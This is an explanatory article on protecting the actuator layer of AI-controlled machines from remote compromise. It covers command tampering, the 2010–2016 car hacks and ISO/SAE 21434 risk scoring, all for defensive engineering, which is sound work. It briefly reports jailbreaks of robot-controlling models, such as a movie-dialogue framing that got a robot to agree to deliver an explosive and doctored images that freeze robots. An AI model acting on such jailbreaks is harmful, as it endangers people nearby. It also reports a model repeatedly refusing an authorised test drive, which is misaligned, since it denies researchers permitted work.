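# Protecting the actuator layer beneath an aligned AI controller from remote compromise

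## From the AI's decision to physical motion

AI systems now drive cars, move robot arms, and adjust pumps and valves by issuing commands. Software, small computers and wiring carry each command to a device that moves something. Anyone who gains control of any part of this path can make the machine do harm even when the AI system's decisions are correct.

The *controller* is the AI system, including its planner, that decides what the machine should do. An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a brake, a motor or a valve. The *command path* is all the software, computers and networks that a command crosses between the controller and an actuator. The *actuator layer* is the last part of that path and consists of the actuators, the small computers that drive them and the network that joins them. *Remote compromise* means gaining control of part of a machine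 over a network or radio link, without touching it. *Behavioural alignment* means that an AI system's chosen outputs match what its overseers intend.

### One steering command, from model to motor

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose AI models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. Each model received camera images and returned commands, such as "steer slightly left", as a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway.

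Suppose the model outputs a steering command of 10% left. The team set 100% to mean 180 degrees of steering-wheel angle, so the command means 18 degrees. It travels from a laptop over a phone's wireless hotspot to a small aftermarket computer on the windscreen. Software there, built on the open-source driving program openpilot, converts the percentage to a wheel angle and the angle to a target curvature, which is how tightly the car's path should bend. A low-level controller then calculates how much turning force to request, within fixed bounds. It does not choose where the car goes and only works to close the gap between the requested and measured steering.

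The request for force travels over the *CAN bus*, the shared wiring on which a vehicle's control units broadcast short messages. By default, these messages carry no proof of who sent them. The power steering's *electronic control unit* (ECU), a small computer that runs one function, receives the message and drives the motor that turns the wheels. The measured steering angle returns along the same path, and the model receives it with the next camera image. Many production cars also have a *gateway* on this path, a device that decides which messages may pass between two networks.

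Models built for driving often don't output steering requests directly. Several of the systems that *Language2Drive* (2026) tested in simulation output a trajectory or a series of waypoints (points the car should pass through), and a separate tracker converts these into steering and speed. In such a car, "slightly left" becomes a steering command outside the model, in software that alignment training has not shaped.

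### The command issued and the command received

The controller issues a command, *u*, and the actuator receives a command, *u′*. Developers train a model to produce good values of *u*, and evaluators score *u*, but harm depends on *u′*. Behavioural alignment is therefore a property of *u* only, and it carries over to the machine's behaviour only as far as the command path keeps *u′* equal to *u*, or close enough.

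Simulated tests usually build that equality in. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a driving benchmark for vision-language models, the software parses the model's answer into a steering intent and a target speed, applies the resulting command to the simulated car and holds it until the next answer. This is a sensible way to test driving skill, but it leaves out every part below the model that an attacker might reach. Simulators commonly assume fixed delays and actuators that respond the same way every time, according to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies.

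Real actuators don't follow commands exactly, even without an attacker. When the models in the Corolla commanded 100% steering, the wheel reached a median of about 130 degrees instead of 180, partly because the commands ended before the wheel could get there. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a requested change from a standstill, against 1.9 seconds when the car was already rolling. One command for 1 metre per second produced 2.8 metres per second. A controller has to treat some mismatch between command and motion as normal, which makes tampering harder to detect.

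### Four ways the two can part

**Replacement.** An attacker who can send messages on the machine's internal network may send their own commands. Feng and colleagues trace such a case in a robot: an unauthorised program joins the middleware, the software that passes messages between the robot's components, and a false speed setting takes the motor outside its safe range. The AI model plays no part in this. If its feedback is accurate, though, an aligned controller has a good chance of noticing, because the wheel moves when the controller hasn't told it to. The controller can steer the other way, warn the people nearby, or brake if the attacker doesn't control the path to the brakes. It cannot stop the motor from acting on the attacker's messages.

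**Alteration.** An attacker changes a genuine command before it reaches the actuator. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots run by language models, includes an attacker on the wireless link who modifies commands in transit. Small changes are hard to notice. If every steering request arrived a fifth weaker, a capable controller would probably ask for more, as it would on worn tyres, and the car would stay on course without anyone detecting the attack. The *DrivingBench* models could compare the steering they requested with the steering measured, since the interface reported measured steering on the same scale as the request. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, remarked that measured steering was still about 1% two seconds into a command. This was ordinary lag, but the model could not have distinguished it from sabotage by that number alone.

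**Blocking or delay.** A command that was right when issued can be wrong by the time it arrives. With Astra driving, the Corolla already travelled a median of about 4 metres between the camera taking an image and the car accepting the command based on it. At the test's top speed, each extra second of delay would add 3.5 metres. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* also lists replay, in which an attacker records a valid command and sends it again later. The controller may detect that the actuators are not responding or are carrying out an old command, but a stop command sent down the same path is lost too. The stop therefore has to be triggered further down the path, without waiting for a message. *DrivingBench* used a simple timer that braked the car if a command's set duration, between 5 and 60 seconds, ran out before a new command arrived. Such a timer protects against breaks above the computer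 that runs it, but a break below that computer requires another timer closer to the brakes.

In a **false feedback** attack, the attacker falsifies the readings sent back to the controller, which then corrects an error that doesn't exist and issues the wrong command. *u* and *u′* may still be identical. False readings can also hide one of the other three attacks. Feng and colleagues cite a research attack on an industrial robot that changed the physical process while the monitoring data continued to look normal. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an older theoretical result that false measurements can make a standard class of linear control systems unstable without setting off the failure detector.

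A controller can catch false feedback only with a second source of evidence. If the steering sensor reports straight ahead while the camera shows the road swinging to one side, one of them is wrong. Feng and colleagues recommend such cross-checks, for instance between motion estimated from images and motion measured by inertial sensors. These checks fail if the attacker controls both sources. When the controller can't establish which commands or observations to trust, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, advises restricting the actions that depend on the doubtful ones. An AI controller may still be a poor monitor of its own machine, because normal variation and tampering can look very similar.

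### Attacks on the model, and attacks beneath it

Much of the published research on attacking AI-run robots targets the model. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick the AI systems in charge into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering's own account, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), describes how researchers framed their instructions as movie dialogue and got a robot's chatbot to agree to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails. Alignment training mostly taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which helps less with robots because an ordinary action like pouring hot water becomes dangerous when a hand is where the mug should be.

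*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) tested three robots, found that thinly disguised requests were enough to jailbreak them, and called such machines "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". The evidence on more recent models is mixed. Astra repeatedly refused to drive the Corolla in an empty car park until the *DrivingBench* team had reworked both the prompt and the interface. But Ramabadran and colleagues note that the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm in another test.

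Attacks on the model can also come through images. Ma and colleagues describe misleading signs placed in a scene that override a robot's instructions, and doctored images that lead the model to output "stop" so that the robot freezes. To a bystander, the frozen robot looks the same as one whose commands someone has blocked. A trustworthy log of issued commands would distinguish them, because it would contain "stop" in the first case and the robot's normal commands in the second. An attack on the model changes *u*, where evaluators can find the change and further training may reduce it, whereas an attack beneath the model leaves *u* as it was or corrupts it only through false feedback.

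Robey and colleagues propose three defences: explicit rules for the AI system, safety checkpoints at several stages of the robot, and training data that covers safety. The rules and training act on the model, so they can't protect a command after it leaves the model. The checkpoints can, if they sit below the point where the attacker gets in.

This year's surveys do cover attacks beneath the model. *SoK* (2026), on robots built around large pretrained models, treats compromise of the middleware separately from jailbreaks and hijacked plans. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts and changes messages between two components, alongside attacks on the model itself. Ma and colleagues sort the older kind of threat into attacks on sensors, control loops, actuators and timing, a grouping close to the four ways above.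 They cite car research, including work by Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who carried out the 2015 Jeep hack, as evidence that commands injected on a CAN bus can override the driver. Feng and colleagues write that a compromised actuator may "modify or bypass an otherwise valid VLA command". A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into movements.

*Physical AI* states most plainly that someone may alter a planner's valid commands before they arrive, and that "protecting the foundation model alone is therefore insufficient". The monograph argues this but does not measure it. Most of the experiments behind the surveys' accounts of the lower layers used cars, industrial robots and surgical robots without a modern AI model controlling them. This gap matters for estimating how often such attacks would succeed or how an aligned model would respond. It matters much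 less for the claim itself, because one valid command altered in transit is enough to show that a sound model doesn't guarantee a safe machine.

*Physical AI* also notes that a wrong output from the model need not hurt anyone if independent safeguards can stop it. Work on the lower layers therefore helps against both kinds of attack. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly argues that safety trained into a model creates no "non-bypassable runtime boundary" between decision and execution. The component usually proposed as that boundary is a *safety filter*, which blocks or alters commands outside set limits before they reach the actuator.

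### What an AI controller adds to an old problem

A security engineer could fairly object that nothing here is new, because the steering motor turns the same way whether a person, a conventional autopilot or a language model issued the command. *Operational technology*, the computers and networks that run physical systems such as power, water and factories, has had its own security practice for decades. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, already puts human safety first, treats long or irregular delays as unacceptable, and warns that keeping a system off other networks is no longer enough protection. It also rules out any security measure that impairs safety, which limits the checks that can be added to a braking system.

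The objection is mostly right, and the defences for an AI-run machine are mostly the established ones. Ma and colleagues claim more novelty, arguing that AI systems with bodies fail in ways that neither model security nor traditional control security explains. For example, the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and small errors grow as they pass around the control loop. Both points are true, but they aren't unique to AI, since they also apply to a human driving on ice. Their main lesson for the command path is that a tampered command can do harm while staying within every fixed limit.

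Three differences look more specific to AI controllers. First, the path tends to get longer. The *DrivingBench* car had a laptop and a phone hotspot between the driver and the steering, unlike an ordinary Corolla. An attacker might be able to reach each added link remotely.

The models driving the Corolla learned how the car responded by watching it, which helped Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 improve markedly between attempts. False feedback could therefore teach a controller to expect the wrong response from the car. Even accurate feedback can mislead. After its second attempt, Fable concluded that the car turned more sharply than expected and planned to use 30% steering by default, but its third attempt ended when a 30% right turn proved far too gentle. Feng and colleagues describe how the effects of tampering can compound when unexpected motion changes the scene, which then affects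 the model's next decision.

A human driver who feels the wheel pull can react in about a second, while the models in the Corolla took a median of 4.9 to 22.2 seconds, depending on the model, to go from their previous tool call to a new motion command. All ten failed attempts ended because a person behind the wheel, with a foot over the brake, pressed it. A driverless car has no such person, so it needs something else that can brake when the AI's commands are no longer getting through.

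## What published car hacks showed

Cars provide the fullest public record of attacks beneath a sound controller. Four demonstrations published between 2010 and 2016 showed first what an attacker on a car's internal network can do, and then that the attacker can be far from the car. The controller in each case was a human driver. The attacks made the car do things the driver didn't intend, without misleading the driver or changing what the driver wanted.

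### From inside the car, 2010

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego investigated what an attacker could do once connected to a car's internal network. Earlier researchers had mostly described such attacks in theory or sent false messages to single components in a laboratory. Koscher's team used a complete car and plugged their own equipment into its diagnostic port, the socket where mechanics connect their tools.

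By sending messages on the car's CAN bus, attackers could control the lights, locks, engine and brakes. They could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal, so the brakes received the attackers' command *u′* even when the driver issued a correct command *u*. This worked because CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them.

The car had more than one CAN bus. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) reports that, according to industry experts, the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of integration. The team had first assumed that the split was a security measure to keep critical units apart from lesser ones, such as the radio. Some functions need both buses, so a few control units were connected to both. The team could cross from one bus to the other by changing the software in one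 of those units, which shows that separating networks adds little protection if an intruder can reprogram a device that joins them.

Critics objected that the attack needed someone inside the car, and that a person who can reach the diagnostic port can also cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, largely the same team, called this criticism justifiable and set out to answer it.

### From a distance, 2011

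The team studied a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. Its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of the model that year. The team tested two equivalent cars so that the results would not depend on a quirk of one. They extracted the software from units that receive input from outside the car and searched it for flaws. They assumed that an attacker could buy and study a car of the same model beforehand but had no physical access to the victim's car.

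The nearest way in was a workshop tool that mechanics plug into the diagnostic port. An attacker on the workshop's wireless network could take over the tool, which would then compromise the cars it serviced and could spread the infection to other tools. Playing a music disc with a doctored song also compromised the car. An attacker could get in over Bluetooth through a driver's phone they had already compromised, or by keeping a device near the running car for about ten hours on average. The car's built-in cellular connection, meant for services such as automatic crash calls, let an attacker in from any distance without alerting the driver. The team rated the effort needed to develop the cellular attack as medium to high, and the effort for the workshop attack as low.

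Each of these routes gave an attacker complete control of the car's systems. The unit that handled the phone connection was connected to all of the car's CAN buses. The media player was not, but an attacker could reach the other buses through the units that bridged them. Compromising any control unit on any bus was therefore "sufficient to compromise the entire vehicle".

Several of the flaws lay where one company's software met another's. In both the Bluetooth and the cellular case, the flaw was in custom code that connected a purchased component to the rest of the unit. The disc player also had an update function that the team believed was left over in the supplier's code. A manufacturer that checked each supplier's part separately could easily have missed these flaws.

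To show that an attacker could command many cars at once, the team compromised two that were more than 1,000 miles apart and used a single command to make both chime, an action chosen for safety. In another test they had a car unlock its doors, start its engine and release its gear lock, so that an accomplice without the key could drive it back and forth. The 2010 tests had shown that the brakes could be controlled from the car's internal network, and the 2011 tests showed remote ways onto that network. Together, these results suggested that a remote attacker could reach the brakes. The team knew of no such attacks by criminals, and called the idea of someone disabling the brakes of many fast-moving cars "highly speculative".

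The researchers recommended stopgap measures for manufacturers to use until the car's networks could be redesigned more deeply. They did not name the manufacturer, though Fierce Electronics' 2016 news report *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* credits Koscher with an early technique against General Motors' OnStar service.

### The unaltered Jeep, 2015

In 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wired a laptop to a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape and made the cars brake suddenly at high speed and steer towards oncoming traffic. Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* (2015) that manufacturers dismissed the work because it required physical access, so "we figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely".

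In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) remotely compromised a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The car had not been modified, which answered the common objection that remote attacks worked only on cars prepared beforehand.

The hackers got into the Jeep through Uconnect, its touch-screen radio and entertainment unit, which had its own cellular connection. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, told the regulator that a communications port had been left open by accident, so the radio accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. The radio's firewall was "widely open by default". An attacker needed access to Sprint's mobile network, according to the CERT Coordination Center's warning, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). The center gave the flaw a base severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

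Miller and Valasek used the radio to reach the systems that drive the car. They disabled the transmission while a *WIRED* reporter was driving on a highway, and the reporter had to stop and restart the car to restore normal operation. The driver's request for power was correct, but the attack blocked it. They could also operate the air conditioning and windscreen wipers, and track the Jeep's position and speed. Later in the test, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

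The attack was possible because the entertainment unit could be reached remotely and had a path to the driving controls. The 2011 sedan had the same two weaknesses, but the Jeep is still the most important of the four cases because Miller and Valasek carried out the whole attack on a named, current, unmodified model on a public road. The same family of radios was also in Ram pickups, Chrysler saloons and Dodge sports cars, so an oversight in one supplier's radio became a safety problem for more than a million vehicles.

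### Why some effects worked only at low speed

Miller and Valasek could cut the Jeep's transmission on the highway. They could switch off the engine completely, brake abruptly or disable the brakes only at lower speeds, and could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. Fowler (2016) put the limit for the more dangerous effects at 5 miles per hour (about 8 kilometres per hour) in the Associated Press report *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*.

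The two researchers spent much of the following year working out why. The Jeep's safety systems blocked remote attempts to jerk the wheel or slam on the brakes above 5 miles per hour. The control unit that normally commanded the steering or brakes also interfered, because it was still sending genuine messages that contradicted the false ones. Parking assistance probably explains why the steering responded when the Jeep was in reverse, since backing into a space was one of the few times a car of that period needed to turn its own wheel.

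These safeguards were further down the command path than the radio, so an attacker who controlled the radio did not automatically control them. They made the 2015 attack much less dangerous, but a car that loses power in fast traffic can still cause a crash, and so can one that loses its brakes at 5 miles per hour near pedestrians.

### The carrier's block and the recall

Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness since January 2014, when an outside firm found it during a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system. The radio's supplier began work on a fix at once, and new vehicles started to receive it in July 2014. Vehicles from the 2013 and 2014 model years did not get the fix until 16 July 2015, when FCA US released an update that owners could download or have a dealer install. That was less than a week before *WIRED* published its article.

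Sprint then changed its network to block access to the open port. It tested the block in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day, without any action by owners. The block only covered attacks over the cellular network. Someone within about 30 metres could still have reached the radio over a short-range wireless link in the roughly 3% of vehicles whose owners subscribed to a mobile hotspot, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017).

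The software update closed both routes. The company recalled 1,416,903 vehicles to install it and mailed owners the update on a USB drive. By late April 2016, nine months after the recall began, about 75% of the vehicles had the fix, so for months many owners had only the carrier's block to protect them. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records that the share reached 98.6% in July 2017. A second recall, in August 2015, covered 7,810 Jeep Renegades. The US road-safety regulator listed both recalls under the heading *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities*.

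The company maintained that the flaw was not a "defect" in the legal sense, but it agreed to a safety recall after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for one. It also wrote that exploiting the flaw had "required" physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek needed a Jeep of their own to study while they developed the attack, but they did not need to touch the car they attacked.

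A day after the company filed the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and whether the vehicles had other security flaws. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2015), lists no complaints, crashes or injuries from NHTSA's own records. Its only entry is the researchers' demonstration, under "Other".

As Fiat Chrysler described them, the block and the update both kept outsiders away from the radio, but neither separated the radio from the driving controls. The next person to find a way into the radio might have reached those controls by the same path. The CERT Coordination Center similarly advised that updates were necessary but insufficient, and that manufacturers should isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications units, or carefully limit access to them.

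### Steering at speed, 2016

A year later, Miller and Valasek got around the low-speed limits on the same 2014 Jeep, this time with a laptop connected to the diagnostic port. They first used a mode meant for software updates to take offline the control unit that sent genuine commands, so no genuine messages contradicted the false ones.

The effects were much more dangerous. They turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 miles per hour. They could also disable the power steering, which made the wheel very hard to turn, and lock the electronic parking brake so that it stayed on after a restart. They used a different method to make the Jeep accelerate through its cruise control. Some news reports said they controlled the brakes as well, but Miller said "we never directly influenced the brakes", mainly because the pair did not have the anti-lock braking unit's software to study.

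The company replied that the attack required a computer plugged into the car, and that the researchers had therefore found no new remote way in, Fierce Electronics reported. It also said that the Jeep appeared to be running older software, and that the attack was "highly unlikely" to work on a car with the latest version. Miller and Valasek answered that the updated entertainment software probably would not have blocked the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration* (2016). They also disputed the company's claim that the 2015 fixes made a remote version impossible.

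Fiat Chrysler was right that the 2016 work did not show a new way to get in remotely. The researchers had the stronger argument about the software update, because it protected the radio and their attack entered through the diagnostic port, bypassing the radio. The update would have stopped the attack only if it had also changed how the other control units handled messages, and the company's published descriptions mention no such change. Carrying out the attack remotely would have required another way onto the right CAN bus. Koscher, commenting at the time, expected remote flaws to keep turning up and said that an attacker who used one to reach that bus could take "pretty dramatic control of the car".

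The 2016 attack also showed a weakness in the earlier safeguards. Part of the Jeep's protection at speed had depended on a genuine control unit continuing to transmit, so the attackers removed that protection by silencing the unit.

### Malicious attacks since then

No malicious remote attack on the steering or brakes of a moving car appears to be on public record as of December 2026. Tamás Pentz, head of intelligence at the car-security firm PCA Cyber Security, told the BBC that most vulnerabilities appear only in research and that there are no records of such attacks (McManus, 2026, *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*). He thought that criminals either lack the technical means or see too little profit in it. Miller and Valasek similarly told their audience in 2016 that their attack took a lot of time and was not something the average person needed to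 worry about.

Criminals have used parts of these techniques for other purposes. In 2023 thieves stole a security researcher's car by reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight, which, like the 2010 work, required physical access to the car. In January 2026 attackers broke into the computer systems of Delta, a Russian car-alarm company, and some owners then could not unlock or start their vehicles through its app. That attack was remote, but it blocked commands to locks and engines and did not take over a moving car.

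Attackers may be more likely to disable vehicles than to take control of them. According to Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), remote hijacking is harder than headlines suggest, and the shutdown of whole fleets is more realistic. The article cites a Norwegian investigation of Chinese-built electric buses, whose manufacturers kept remote access to certain systems through a cellular connection. The authorities were concerned that someone abroad could stop the buses, rather than drive them.

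Someone with a manufacturer's remote access to a vehicle also doesn't need to break into it. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (September 2026) describes a demonstration for the Australian television programme *Four Corners* that simulated this access and showed how someone could abuse it. The company used a pickup it owned and stressed that the work was never about gaining initial access. The demonstration therefore shows more about how much depends on whoever controls the manufacturer's systems than about how easily a stranger could get in.

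The lack of recorded attacks is less reassuring than it may seem. NHTSA's figure of zero in 2015 was a count of reports, and a driver whose brakes failed because of tampering would probably have reported a mechanical fault. Counts of software flaws don't show how many attacks went unrecorded either. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes an analysis by Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg of 413 car-related vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from that period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Basu also cautioned that many of the flaws may give no access to driving controls, and that the study cannot establish what share of cars could be hacked.

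The four founding cases are even less suited to estimating how often cars are attacked, because skilled researchers chose a few models, studied them for months or years, and published what worked. Their results prove that the attacks were possible on those cars, but don't show how a 2026 model would fare. PCA has demonstrated, however, that an entertainment system can still sometimes give access to steering. Pentz said that this depends on how well the manufacturer separates the two, and that complete separation isn't practical because functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and control of the car.

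The cases also don't show whether an AI controller would cope better or worse than a human, because a person was driving every time. The *WIRED* reporter could recognise that something was wrong, stop the Jeep and restart it. But a human driver was not a dependable safeguard. In one of the 2016 tests, Valasek went into a ditch even though he knew that Miller was about to attack from the back seat.

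### What would have stopped each attack

The same few protections recur across the cases. *Segmentation* means dividing a machine's network so that control of one part does not give control of the others. A *message authentication code* is a short cryptographic tag that lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether it was changed. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each attack worked, since the researchers did not repeat their attacks on cars with these protections.

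| Case | Way in | Boundary crossed | Physical effect | Protection that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koscher and colleagues, 2010 | Equipment plugged into the diagnostic port | From one CAN bus to another, through control units that sat on both | Brakes applied or released against the driver's wishes; control of the engine | Message authentication codes on driving commands, with keys that the plugged-in equipment did not have |
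| Checkoway and colleagues, 2011 | Workshop tool, music disc, Bluetooth or cellular connection | From the media player or phone unit to every other control unit | Doors unlocked and engine started remotely; full control of the car's systems | Segmentation, with a gateway that passes only the messages each function needs; safer handling of outside input would have closed the individual routes |
| Valasek and Miller, 2015 | Open port on the radio, reached over the cellular network | From the entertainment unit to the driving controls | Transmission disabled on a highway; brakes and steering affected at low speed | A closed port, which the carrier's block achieved for long-range attacks; segmentation would also have contained an attacker who found another way into the radio |
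| Miller and Valasek, 2016 | Laptop plugged into the diagnostic port | From the diagnostic port to the control unit that sent genuine commands, which they took offline | Sharp steering at 60 miles per hour; unwanted acceleration | Control units that refuse to enter update mode while the car is moving; for the steering, a limit on sharp turns at speed inside the steering unit itself |

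## Analysing the threats and rating the risk

No manufacturer can add every protection to every part of a machine, so engineers first work out which attacks would do the most harm and how much effort each would take. The car industry's procedure for this is *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, has described the steps since 2021, and UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment before a new vehicle type can be approved.

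The team defines what it is analysing, lists what needs protecting, describes the threats and rates the harm each could do. It then traces how an attacker could carry out each threat, rates the effort required, combines harm and effort into a risk value and decides how to respond. The steps are the same whether a person or an AI system chose the steering angle, but several of the results differ.

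### The steering command as an asset

The analysis covers an *item*, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) defines as the component or set of components that carry out a function of the vehicle. For steering in a driverless car laid out like the *DrivingBench* Corolla, the item includes the AI model, the whole command path, the steering motor and the sensors that report back. It also includes every wireless link and remote server that a command crosses, as well as those that deliver software updates.

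An *asset* is anything in the item whose compromise could cause harm. *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026) gives the common properties to protect in an asset as availability, integrity and confidentiality. A steering command needs authenticity (it comes from the controller), integrity (nobody has changed it) and timeliness (it arrives while it is still the right command). Confidentiality hardly matters here, because an eavesdropper gains very little from learning that the car is turning left. Timeliness is close to availability, but it also rules out a replayed command, which is genuine and unaltered but out of date. The feedback needs the same three properties as the command, because the controller uses it to choose the next command.

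A *threat scenario* describes how an asset could lose one of its properties, and a *damage scenario* describes what then happens to people on or near the road. To avoid missing any, many teams work through STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the steering command, the list might begin like this:

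| Property lost | Threat scenario | Damage scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of the command | The steering unit acts on requests that the controller did not send | The car leaves its lane |
| Integrity of the command | Someone changes a genuine request on its way | The car turns too sharply or not enough |
| Timeliness of the command | Requests arrive late, twice or not at all | The car misses a bend or repeats an old turn |
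| Any of the three, for the feedback | The controller receives a false or outdated steering angle | The controller steers to correct an error that doesn't exist |

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, warn against listing a technique as a threat. For example, measuring a chip's power consumption is a technique for carrying out the threat that a secret key leaks. The distinction is also useful for AI controllers, because a team that lists "jailbreak" as a threat will probably look for answers in the model. If the team instead writes "the car makes a turn that its overseers did not intend", it can compare jailbreaking the model with sending false messages on the CAN bus, since both can cause that turn.

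### Rating the harm

Under the standard, analysts rate damage in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and on four levels, from negligible to severe. The safety scale runs from no injuries to life-threatening ones. Analysts rate only the consequence, so an ingenious attack on a trivial function still gets a low impact rating.

They also rate the impact for a particular use. In the *DrivingBench* car park, the car was moving slowly and a person had a foot over the brake, so moderate might be a fair rating for a false steering command. On a motorway, with nobody at the wheel, the same command could kill. A company that moves an AI controller from a test course to public roads therefore has to repeat the impact rating, even if it has not changed the software.

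### Tracing the paths and scoring the effort

An *attack path* is the sequence of steps an attacker takes from the entry point to the compromised asset. On the Jeep, the path ran from the mobile network through the radio to the driving controls. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) argues that ratings can be inaccurate if analysts don't consider the path. Analysts need to know the path to tell whether a weak radio in a particular car is just a nuisance or lets an attacker reach the brakes.

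*Attack feasibility* is how easily someone could complete an attack path, and the standard rates it as high, medium, low or very low. The standard doesn't require a particular rating method, but an annex gives three examples. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be. The rating is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

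Another method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies four weights:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* stands for the attacker's position, *C* for the attack's complexity, *P* for the access rights the attacker needs and *U* for whether a user must act. A result of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. As Breier and Hou show, a physical attack cannot score above 0.91. Both methods therefore rate anything like the 2016 Jeep attack, which needed a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port, as very low whatever the car's defences.

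The third method, *attack potential*, adds up points for five kinds of effort. The standard's example values, which Breier and Hou and *Risk Assessment Graphs* both reproduce, are:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
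| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The steps between scoring levels are uneven. An attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more than one that takes four. That difference alone can move an attack path from high feasibility to low.

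When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example takes the highest feasibility among them, so making an AI model safer may not lower the risk value. Suppose the path through a jailbroken model rates low and the path through the entertainment unit rates high. The threat then rates high. Training the model until the jailbreak path rates very low would not change the risk value for unintended steering, because an attacker could still use the entertainment unit. If both paths rated high, closing only the one through the entertainment unit would not change the risk value either.

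Breier and Hou use this reasoning to decide which attack paths to close first. One path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five kinds of effort. A team should close the dominating path first, then reassess the other, which may now be the easiest way in. Some dominating paths can't be closed, usually because they follow from how the network works. On a CAN bus, for example, any connected device can flood the network and keep the others from transmitting, so an elaborate attack that achieves only the same loss of service adds nothing to the risk.

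### From two ratings to a decision

The standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces, combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team then chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk, for instance by removing the remote link, reduce it with technical protections, share it through insurance or supplier contracts, or retain it. A team that retains a risk because an attack seems too difficult has to record the reason as a *cybersecurity claim*. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly act on risk values of 3 and above, so a team could easily retain the risk from a severe threat with very low feasibility, which is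 rated 2, and record a claim.

### The Jeep, scored twice

The 2015 Jeep attack is documented well enough to score roughly. The standard did not exist then, so the levels below are judgements based on the public record. The left column rates the attack as original research, and the right column rates a repeat of it, using the published details, on a Jeep that is still unprotected.

| Factor | First research | Repetition after publication |
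|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than 6 months: 19 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **5** |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Impact | Severe | Severe |
| **Risk value** | **2** | **5** |

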